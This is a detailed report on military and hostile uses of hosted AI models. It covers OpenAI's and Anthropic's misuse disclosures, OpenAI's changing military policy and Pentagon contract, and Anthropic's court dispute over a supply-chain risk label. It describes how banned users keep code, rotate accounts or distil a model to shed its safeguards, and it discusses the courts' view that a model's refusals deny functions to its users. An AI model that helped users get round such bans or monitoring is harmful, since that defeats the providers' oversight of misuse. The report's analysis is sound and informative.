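OpenAI's published cases are mostly about fraud and propaganda. In February it described a network, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency and took money from Indonesian men. Some users made the scam easy to identify, for example by asking ChatGPT for tax advice and giving their occupation as "scammer". TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August OpenAI banned more accounts belonging to a Cambodian scam operation.

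In October OpenAI exposed a fake research centre that Russians had set up to spread propaganda in Latin America. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the centre hired local people who apparently didn't know who they were working for. Much of what it published was their own research and involved no AI. Another Russian campaign promoted a supposed community of experts based in Israel, but seems to have reached relatively few people, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

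OpenAI concluded in its February report that AI-written text did not determine whether a campaign succeeded. Some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the popularity of the posting account seemed to matter more.

One of Anthropic's cases from 2026 involved a Russian group that the company linked to state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security software detected it. In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps and talk to at least 25,000 real users within two weeks.

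Weapons development was a new category of misuse. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Russian freelancers wrote software that would let a swarm of exploding drones choose targets, including people, and detonate without anyone's approval. They had loaded some of it onto circuit boards, though Anthropic reported no flight. The drones would be the kind of autonomous weapon that the 2015 open letter warned about, but their designers were a small team with rented computers rather than a major military power.

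Anthropic also linked a user to several Chinese research institutions, including the PLA academy whose researchers had helped build ChatBIT. He used Claude to develop software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and partway through the project he changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic banned his accounts, but he had connected the software to another model he was running on an internal network, so he could probably continue without Claude.

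### What remains after a ban

A ban stops a user from getting more help through the accounts the host has found, but the user keeps any code or advice the model has already provided. The first four cases in this table come from Anthropic and the last from OpenAI.

| User | Use of the hosted model | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant working for Mali's state intelligence service | Building a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | The system still runs, using a local model |
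| Weapons developers in northern Yemen | Writing guidance software | They had already built simulation tools that work without Claude |
| Reseller serving virologists | Giving them access to Claude and building its platform | It was back within days, later using new identities |
| Alibaba | Collecting answers to train its own models | It switched to a second pool of accounts |
| User linked to the Chinese police | Editing progress reports on propaganda operations | Before the ban, ChatGPT had refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, which apparently went ahead anyway |

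The Mali case shows how a user can combine the two kinds of model. The consultant used a strong hosted model for the difficult engineering, and the finished system needs only a local model that nobody outside can switch off. Anthropic found that the system let Mali's intelligence officers request a file on any phone number without first showing a court order.

Bans still have some value, because a banned user has to spend time and money to return, and a less determined person may give up. The reseller had enough customers to make it worth coming back.

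### Copying a hosted model

Competitors can also use a hosted model's answers to train their own models, a method called distillation. Anthropic says that Alibaba used more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to improve its Qwen models. Anthropic found that a model trained this way can acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers it learns from contain little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the new model.

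If the copying works as well as Anthropic suggests, keeping Claude on hosted servers does less to prevent misuse than it seems to. Anthropic can monitor everyone who uses Claude, but once another developer publishes weights trained on Claude's answers, anyone can run them unmonitored. It is unclear how much of Qwen's ability came from Claude, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to complain, since these companies sell cheaper competing products.

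According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers so that it could train on Claude's reasoning. One customer, who was probably affiliated with the PLA, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person, taken from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The customer thought he was using a Chinese model, but Anthropic could see his request because Moonshot had passed it to Claude.

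### What developers cannot count

These reports are the best public evidence of how people misuse hosted models, but they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose the cases because they were notable, and that they aren't typical. An increase in published cases might mean more misuse, better detection or a larger team of investigators.

Each company also sees only the activity on its own service, and users often combine several services. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI described a Russian campaign that used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for another company's video generator. The dating apps used Claude for conversation and other models for pictures and short replies. Companies can reconstruct such a case by sharing information, unless part of the work happens on the user's own computer.

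The investigators probably catch careless users more often than careful ones, so the most capable users may be missing from the reports. Three Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they worked. Anthropic acknowledges that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, and that experts can make dangerous research look harmless.

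The damage is even harder to measure. OpenAI estimated that the fake dating agency was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but most of the evidence came from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI could not verify those claims, and the scammers may have exaggerated to impress their bosses.

The companies' choice of what to publish can also suit their interests. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* exposed accounts, probably from China, that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices. The accounts may well have been fake, but OpenAI needs data centres and benefits when people link criticism of them to foreign propaganda. OpenAI did describe the underlying debate as legitimate.

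Outside researchers could judge the reports better if they had access to more of the records. Anthropic has taken a small step by working with the telecoms company Verizon, which included some of its findings in an annual report on data breaches (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). Anthropic also came close to a proper count when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science, but the search could cover only users Anthropic had linked to an institution.

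Even less evidence exists for open-weight models. Reuters learned about ChatBIT because its makers chose to publish their work, but an army that keeps such projects secret could be using Llama without Meta ever finding out.

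## OpenAI's rule against military use, from ban to Pentagon contract

A company that hosts its own model can refuse military users as easily as it bans scammers, if its rules prohibit military use. OpenAI's rules did so until January 2024, when it deleted "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses. Two years later, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says this agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one of its kind, but it has published only a few paragraphs of the text.

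### How the wording changed

The old policy barred any "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and listed weapons development and military use as examples. Read literally, it banned even administrative military uses, such as processing a soldier's expense claims. OpenAI rewrote the policy page on 10 January 2024 without announcing that it had removed the military ban, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The later wordings come from OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) and *Usage policies* (2026).

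| In force | Words that matter to an army |
|---|---|
| Until 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" |
| From 10 January 2024 | Don't "harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" |
| From 29 October 2025 | No "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons" |
| From 20 November 2026 | The same words on weapons, but OpenAI may grant exceptions to partners it approves |

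OpenAI gave two reasons for the 2024 rewrite. Its spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted a few universal principles that people could easily remember, such as "Don't harm others". The second reason was its existing work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. A spokesperson told Army Technology that it "was not clear" whether the old ban on military use allowed such work.

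The complaint about the old rule is fair, since a hospital benefits from patched software whoever pays for the patch. But OpenAI could have solved the problem with an exception for cyber defence, and it deleted the whole phrase instead. Felix declined to say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use. He said only that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property.

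Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the change left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it stayed away from weapons "narrowly defined". For example, the old policy clearly forbade an officer from using ChatGPT to work out which depot should send shells to which battery. Under the new one, OpenAI has to decide whether planning the delivery of shells counts as using a weapon. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on risks including military use, objected that the company had moved from a clear prohibition to an emphasis on flexibility and obeying the law. Because much of warfare is lawful, a requirement to obey the law forbids less than the old ban did.

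The old ban's wording was clearer than its enforcement, though. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and by the time the company rewrote its policy, American military personnel already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

### Shooting down drones

On 4 December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's most significant push into defence so far. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that the companies planned to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's hardware and Lattice software, and to train the models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations.

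OpenAI and Anduril planned to help forces "detect, assess and respond to" aerial threats, according to the announcement reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). Defending soldiers against drones is about the easiest military work to justify, because the target usually has nobody in it, and OpenAI had said in a statement on its approach to national security that some such uses fit its mission. But the announcement also included threats from "legacy manned platforms", which have pilots. Responding to a drone often means destroying it, and a system that does this certainly seems to be a weapon. OpenAI's usage policy still prohibited users from developing or using weapons.

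### A contract for up to $200 million

The Pentagon became a direct customer of OpenAI on 16 June 2025, under a contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI (2025) said it would help the department improve health care for service members and their families, examine its purchasing data, and defend its networks. OpenAI did not mention warfighting, but the Pentagon's own notice described prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

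An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that all uses had to follow the company's policies, which still prohibited developing or using weapons (*‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025). This leaves many warfighting uses open, such as summarising intelligence reports or planning supply routes.

The contract's headline value of $200 million overstates the money involved. The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million. By the end of March 2026 it had extended the work by a year, to June 2027, but the value listed in the contract database HigherGov had risen only from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999. Even the full $200 million would have been about 2% of the $10 billion in yearly revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time. The company probably cared more about becoming an established supplier, and it used the occasion to launch a programme for selling to government.

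### "Minimal refusal rates"

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to extend its AI contracts to classified networks. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon had asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in an updated version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003. Such a model would seldom decline a request from the military.

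OpenAI says it rejected those words and the Pentagon took them out, but the evidence is unclear. The Intercept had sued for final contracts only, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003 that day. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A draft and a final text may have had the same number, which would reconcile the accounts. Publishing the signed version would settle the question. Either way, the Pentagon wanted the language, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed it.

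### The classified agreement of February 2026

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on Friday 27 February 2026. Hours earlier, President Trump had ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI had just held an all-staff meeting, according to Goldman (2026) in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had publicly backed Anthropic earlier that day for standing firm. He later called the deal "definitely rushed".

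The next day, OpenAI listed three "red lines" and published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). After criticism about surveillance, it added two sentences on 2 March.

| Subject | OpenAI's red line | Published contract language |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | The system won't "independently direct" them where law or Pentagon policy "requires human control" |
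| Surveillance | No "mass domestic surveillance" | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" |
| Surveillance, as amended on 2 March | Unchanged | Not "intentionally used for domestic surveillance"; no "deliberate tracking" of Americans, including with purchased data |
| High-stakes decisions | No "high-stakes automated decisions" | The system won't make those that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same authorities |

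In every row, OpenAI's red line forbids more than the contract does. On weapons, the red line is absolute, but the contract forbids a use only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes one of those rules itself. The contract also cites a Pentagon directive of January 2023 that requires the military to test autonomous systems before using them, which implies that their use is allowed.

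OpenAI says that if the government loosened its rules later, the contract's limits wouldn't change, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they exist today. In the published excerpt, however, the weapons directive is the only policy with a date attached, and "applicable law" would more naturally mean whatever law applies at the time. Another part of the contract may specify today's versions, but OpenAI hasn't published such a clause.

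None of the three red lines rules out targeting advice. A model that ranks buildings for a commander to approve isn't directing an autonomous weapon, and the decision isn't automated, since the commander makes it. OpenAI's ordinary policy forbids any use of weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a contract for all lawful purposes, because much of an army's lawful work involves using weapons.

OpenAI addressed this conflict in the policy that took effect on 20 November 2026. The policy prohibits national security uses "without our review and approval" and allows OpenAI to grant particular partners exceptions for uses it would otherwise prohibit. Approved partners must still preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and obey OpenAI's ban on mass domestic surveillance. To tell whether a military contract breaks the policy, an outsider now also has to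 know what OpenAI has approved, whereas in 2023 reading the policy was enough.

### What the analysts doubted

Brad Carson, a former general counsel and under secretary of the US Army, told The Intercept that the wording was "no guardrail at all" (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, 2026). He isn't a neutral judge, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. He doubted that the Pentagon would count it as "surveillance" to use the model to compile files on private citizens from government and commercial databases. The published language doesn't define the word.

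A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the word "intentionally" the "get out of jail free card". American agencies have long distinguished between collecting information about Americans on purpose and collecting it while watching foreigners. They call the second kind incidental and argue that it is legal even when they fully expect it.

OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the models without a new agreement. Carson didn't believe this was in the contract, because such a term would keep the models out of intelligence work for the war in Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said OpenAI could clear up such doubts only by releasing the contract. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, promised a fuller explanation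 of the terms but then told a member of the public that she was not obliged to share them.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the new surveillance language but had not formally signed it. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines, but he didn't quote it.

### A city's worth of location data

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone location records for everyone in an American city from a commercial data broker. The office asks OpenAI's model to find people who have repeatedly been near suspected agents of a foreign government, and to write a file on each person with their home address, workplace and place of worship. Most of the public would call this mass surveillance, because the model has to search the movements of everyone in the city, almost none of whom are suspected of anything.

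In 2021 an investigation by Senator Ron Wyden's office revealed that the Defense Intelligence Agency was buying Americans' location data and using it without a warrant. The Pentagon told Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved the practice. Asked whether the new contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercial data on a large scale, Mulligan answered that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept pointed out that a declassified government report from 2022 describes the Pentagon collecting such data. A judge might find that the practice violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, but someone would have to sue first, and the people affected don't know that the government has files on them.

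So a clause that permits all lawful purposes does not stop the office, as long as its own lawyers decide what is lawful. The ban on "unconstrained monitoring" hardly helps, because the office can call its monitoring constrained. It has the foreign intelligence purpose the contract requires, and it presumably has rules about who may open the files.

The March amendment is better because it expressly mentions personal information that the government has bought, which is the loophole in this example. If the office wanted files on people because they had attended a protest, the amendment would seem to forbid it. But here the office can answer that it is deliberately tracking foreign agents and that the residents are incidental. It could also say that the records identify phones rather than people, at least until the model works out who lives where. The amendment might lead a cautious lawyer to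 reject the plan, but I doubt it would stop a determined one from approving it.

On who settles a disagreement, the amendment records what "the Department understands" the limit to mean. CNBC reported that Altman told staff at a meeting in early March that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology.

### Safeguards that don't depend on lawyers

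OpenAI's better argument is that it doesn't rely on the contract alone. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI keeps control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers that check for forbidden uses. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also "in the loop". The company claims that competitors removed such safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on written policies. If OpenAI can keep a classifier running against the customer's wishes, it has control that Google gave up when it agreed to adjust its filters on request.

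Running models only in the cloud makes one kind of weapon harder to build. A drone that loses its radio link can't use a model in a data centre, so a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board. OpenAI concludes that its models cannot power such weapons. This seems right for a drone that has to fly without a radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for weapons guided by simpler software.

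Running the model in the cloud does less to prevent surveillance. In the example of the city, the model would receive a table of coordinates and times, and an army tracking its own lorries could send the same table. A classifier would have to recognise from the request that the phones belonged to Americans and that the purpose was forbidden. An engineer on the spot might ask about this, but the contract papers that Biddle obtained describe the embedded engineers as helping government staff to install and use the system, and allow the Pentagon to send them to "warfighting support settings". Engineers whose job is to make a customer's project work are in an awkward position to report that customer. The papers contain a section on "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it.

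OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. It signed on the day the government punished Anthropic for refusing similar demands, so it knows roughly how it might be punished for leaving.

OpenAI also argues that abstaining would leave the military worse equipped while potential adversaries are adopting AI. It says it held back from classified work until its safeguards were ready. It also wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI laboratories, and asked the government to offer every laboratory the same terms. That is a reasonable aim, though OpenAI's quick agreement makes it easier for the government to do without a company that objects. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* described the obvious suspicion at the time that if Hegseth wouldn't concede these limits to Anthropic, the ones he conceded to OpenAI a few hours later must be weaker.

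Taking part has had at least one measurable benefit over Google's approach. OpenAI published part of its contract, and public criticism led to changes in the text within days. In a July 2026 letter about the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

### Staff, and the people hired to hold the line

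Sarah Yager, who leads OpenAI's work on human rights, has said that what the military could do with AI "keeps me up at night". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* that Yager, who joined recently, at first suspected her job was a publicity stunt but says she has since had some success in influencing the technology's safety. She is one employee with a professional interest in the subject, so her worries don't show how other staff feel.

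Other recent hires used to work for OpenAI's customer, the Pentagon. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that by late November Zier, a former Pentagon official, was in charge of the company's limits on military AI. On 2 November OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, to advise on national security. Someone who knows how the Pentagon interprets contracts could be very good at closing loopholes, but Driscoll's job includes helping OpenAI's teams understand what security institutions need.

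### "All of humanity"

OpenAI has tried to reconcile this work with its Charter's mission of benefiting all of humanity. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, it admits that governments could use AI to concentrate their power and that AI could amplify the harm from their mistakes. It answers that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI. In the post introducing the principles, it names cyber defence and biological security as areas where AI can favour the defender.

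Some of OpenAI's work fits this well. According to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026), the company gave NATO that access in November 2026. NATO can protect its networks better without harming anyone outside the alliance.

The classified agreement is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's aim of benefiting all of humanity. All the surveillance limits that OpenAI has published concern Americans. They do not protect a family in Tehran or Mogadishu, who are much more likely to be hit by an American strike. OpenAI could reply that democracies need to spy on foreign enemies, and that most people would be worse off if they couldn't. That may be true, but it is an argument for helping one side in the belief that its strength benefits everyone, and OpenAI should make it openly.

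The appeal to democratic institutions also requires those institutions to know what they are overseeing. In August, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* that it would help oversight bodies develop the expertise and tools to check how governments use AI. Those bodies could start with the oversight section of OpenAI's own contract, but they would need the government's permission to read it.

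## Anthropic's two limits on military use and its dispute with the Pentagon

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to supply its models for all lawful purposes, which OpenAI accepted the next day. Anthropic insisted that its models not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred Claude from defence work, and Anthropic sued in two courts. A California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a similar label under another law.

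### Building powerful AI to make it safer

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. They expected somebody to build very powerful AI with or without them, so they thought a safety-focused laboratory should be among the leaders. It could then study the strongest models directly, and competitors and governments would have more reason to listen to it.

Altman had made much the same argument for OpenAI in 2015. As with OpenAI, adding another competitor might simply make every AI company move faster. To be different from other AI companies, Anthropic must also be willing to turn down business for the sake of safety.

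Anthropic reasoned similarly about defence. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote of the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". By his account, Anthropic was the first developer of leading models to put them on the government's classified networks, and the first to build custom models for national security customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon included Anthropic in a $200 million AI contract, and it also made agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

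So Anthropic was a willing military supplier, and a more eager one than Google had been in 2018.

### Two limits, two reasons

Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. It barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei counted a weapon as fully autonomous only if it selects and attacks targets with people "out of the loop entirely".

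His objection to such weapons is mostly practical. He wrote that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to run them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making AI more reliable.

He objected to mass domestic surveillance on moral grounds, calling it incompatible with democratic values, so a more accurate model would make the problem worse. He admitted that some of this surveillance is currently legal, such as using AI to combine data that the government has bought without a warrant, but said the law had not caught up with the technology.

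This difference affects how long each limit should last. If AI became reliable enough and the military had proper oversight, Anthropic would have little reason to keep the limit on weapons. The limit on surveillance would need to stay until Congress changed the law, and possibly afterwards.

Both limits are narrow and, like OpenAI's red lines, do little to protect people outside the United States. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work and partly autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine. The limits would allow Claude to rank buildings for a commander to bomb, as long as the commander made the decision, and to analyse the phone records of everyone in Tehran.

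### Claude in military operations

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with "various military operations" in 2024, according to the April court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. The public knows very little about what it did in any particular operation.

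The best-known case is the raid of 3 January 2026 in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic filed in court press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote in a memo that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude for a sensitive operation abroad. He said this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might disable its software.

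Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to particular military operations. Both accounts could be true if the executive only asked a question that Palantir or the Pentagon took as an objection. Neither limit obviously covers a raid by soldiers in a foreign country.

A supplier that can't see what happens on a classified network has to ask its customers whether they are keeping to the terms. If the Pentagon treats asking as a sign of disloyalty, the supplier can't check compliance. But Michael's worry is also understandable, because people planning a raid need to know that the software will be available during it.

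### From the January directive to the removal order

In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept that language. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called this "a simple, commonsense request" in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, and said the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

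According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American company. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic drop the limits. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, because one implies that Claude is a danger and the other that it is essential. They conflict less than he suggests, because an army can depend heavily on a supplier it doesn't trust and would have good reason to worry about that. It is harder to explain why the Pentagon would force such a supplier to keep supplying it.

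The Pentagon sent new contract wording shortly before the deadline, but Anthropic said the wording made "virtually no progress" on either limit (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, 2026). Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's demands on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and that Anthropic would help it switch without disrupting military operations.

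On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military must cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* quotes examples the California court later gave of how far these orders reached. The National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude could not have been a defence contractor.

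Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Anthropic received the determination the next day in two letters, each relying on a different law, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days.

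Those 180 days ran until 2 September, well into the war with Iran. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The delay weakens the claim that Claude was too dangerous to leave in place while the company had a chance to respond, though it may just mean that the software was hard to replace.

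The Pentagon soon had alternatives. On 1 May it announced its classified-network agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed both of its cases on 9 March. It couldn't combine them, because Congress had given one appeals court in Washington sole authority to review exclusions under the 2018 law.

| | California case | Washington case |
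|---|---|---|
| Court | Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge | Three federal appeals judges |
| Law behind the label | Section 3252, on risks to defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Other measures in dispute | Trump's ban for all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial ties | None |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: left the label in force |
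| Main ruling | 27 August: set the label aside as unlawful retaliation | 25 September: upheld the label by 2 to 1 |

Lin wrote in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the underlying debate was about who should decide which tasks are safe for the Pentagon's AI tools to perform. She did not have to settle that debate, only whether the government had broken the law by going beyond finding another supplier. She wrote that nothing in the law supported the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

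In Washington, Anthropic asked the judges to suspend the other label while they considered the case. It presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. All three judges refused. According to MeriTalk, they described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company and were reluctant to manage the military's AI purchases "during an active military conflict".

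In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on every claim except that Trump had exceeded his authority. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim". She wrote that neither the Constitution nor the law allowed "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported.

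### What it means to "manipulate" a product

The Washington case depended largely on the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The law defines it as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation to spy through it, disrupt it or "deny" its function.

Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026, No. 26-1049). They relied on dictionary definitions, which CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes. "Manipulate" means "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" means "to decline to grant or allow". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some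 tasks, so it controls the product's design in a way that withholds functions from the Pentagon. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but held that its motives were irrelevant.

The majority had some evidence of a practical problem, because Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. These restrictions go beyond the contract, because Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. A user therefore couldn't be sure that Claude would do a task, even if the contract allowed it.

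Anthropic answered that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". It has also said it can't control its models once they run in classified settings, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude and that the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber".

Unlike most military equipment, an AI model can behave differently after an update. A new version might refuse to help plan a raid that the old one would have helped plan. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by testing each new version and keeping the old one until the new one passed. The law allows an exclusion only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", so the majority had to explain why such testing wasn't enough. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the cost and delay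 of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. This is the majority's best practical argument, since a contractor's product that runs on Claude would bring the same restrictions back into the Pentagon's systems.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. At the May hearing, she had said, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness".

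The wording gives both readings some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others don't all require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" would normally mean doing something similar to the acts already listed, and openly refusing to permit a use is not much like sabotage. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's statements about the threats behind the law also count against the dictionary reading.

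Henderson has the better argument, mainly because the majority's definition is so broad. Almost every software maker withholds some functions, for example by limiting how many people may use a program. OpenAI controls the classifiers around its models and says it will use them to enforce its limits, so under the majority's definition it also manipulates its product to deny the Pentagon functions. At the hearing, Katsas also worried that the model was unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions apply to large AI models generally, including the ones that would replace Claude.

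### Retaliation or a failed negotiation

The two courts can reach different conclusions about the labels without contradicting each other, because section 3252 defines risk more narrowly. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that definition. Their free speech rulings are much harder to reconcile, since Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism and the appeals court majority found no link between that criticism and the government's actions.

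To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. The majority agreed that Anthropic had shown the first two, and relied on the timeline quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) to assess the third. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, but the Pentagon still gave it a contract and wanted to expand the relationship. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long article in January calling for limits on AI-powered weapons, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

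This is good evidence that Anthropic's general views on AI didn't cause the exclusion. It is less useful for judging whether the government was angry that Anthropic had refused in public. In its own records, the Pentagon complained of the company's "hostile manner through the press", which Lin treated as evidence of the real motive. In a post on 27 February, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", though as the majority pointed out, he also directly addressed the company's refusal to allow every lawful use.

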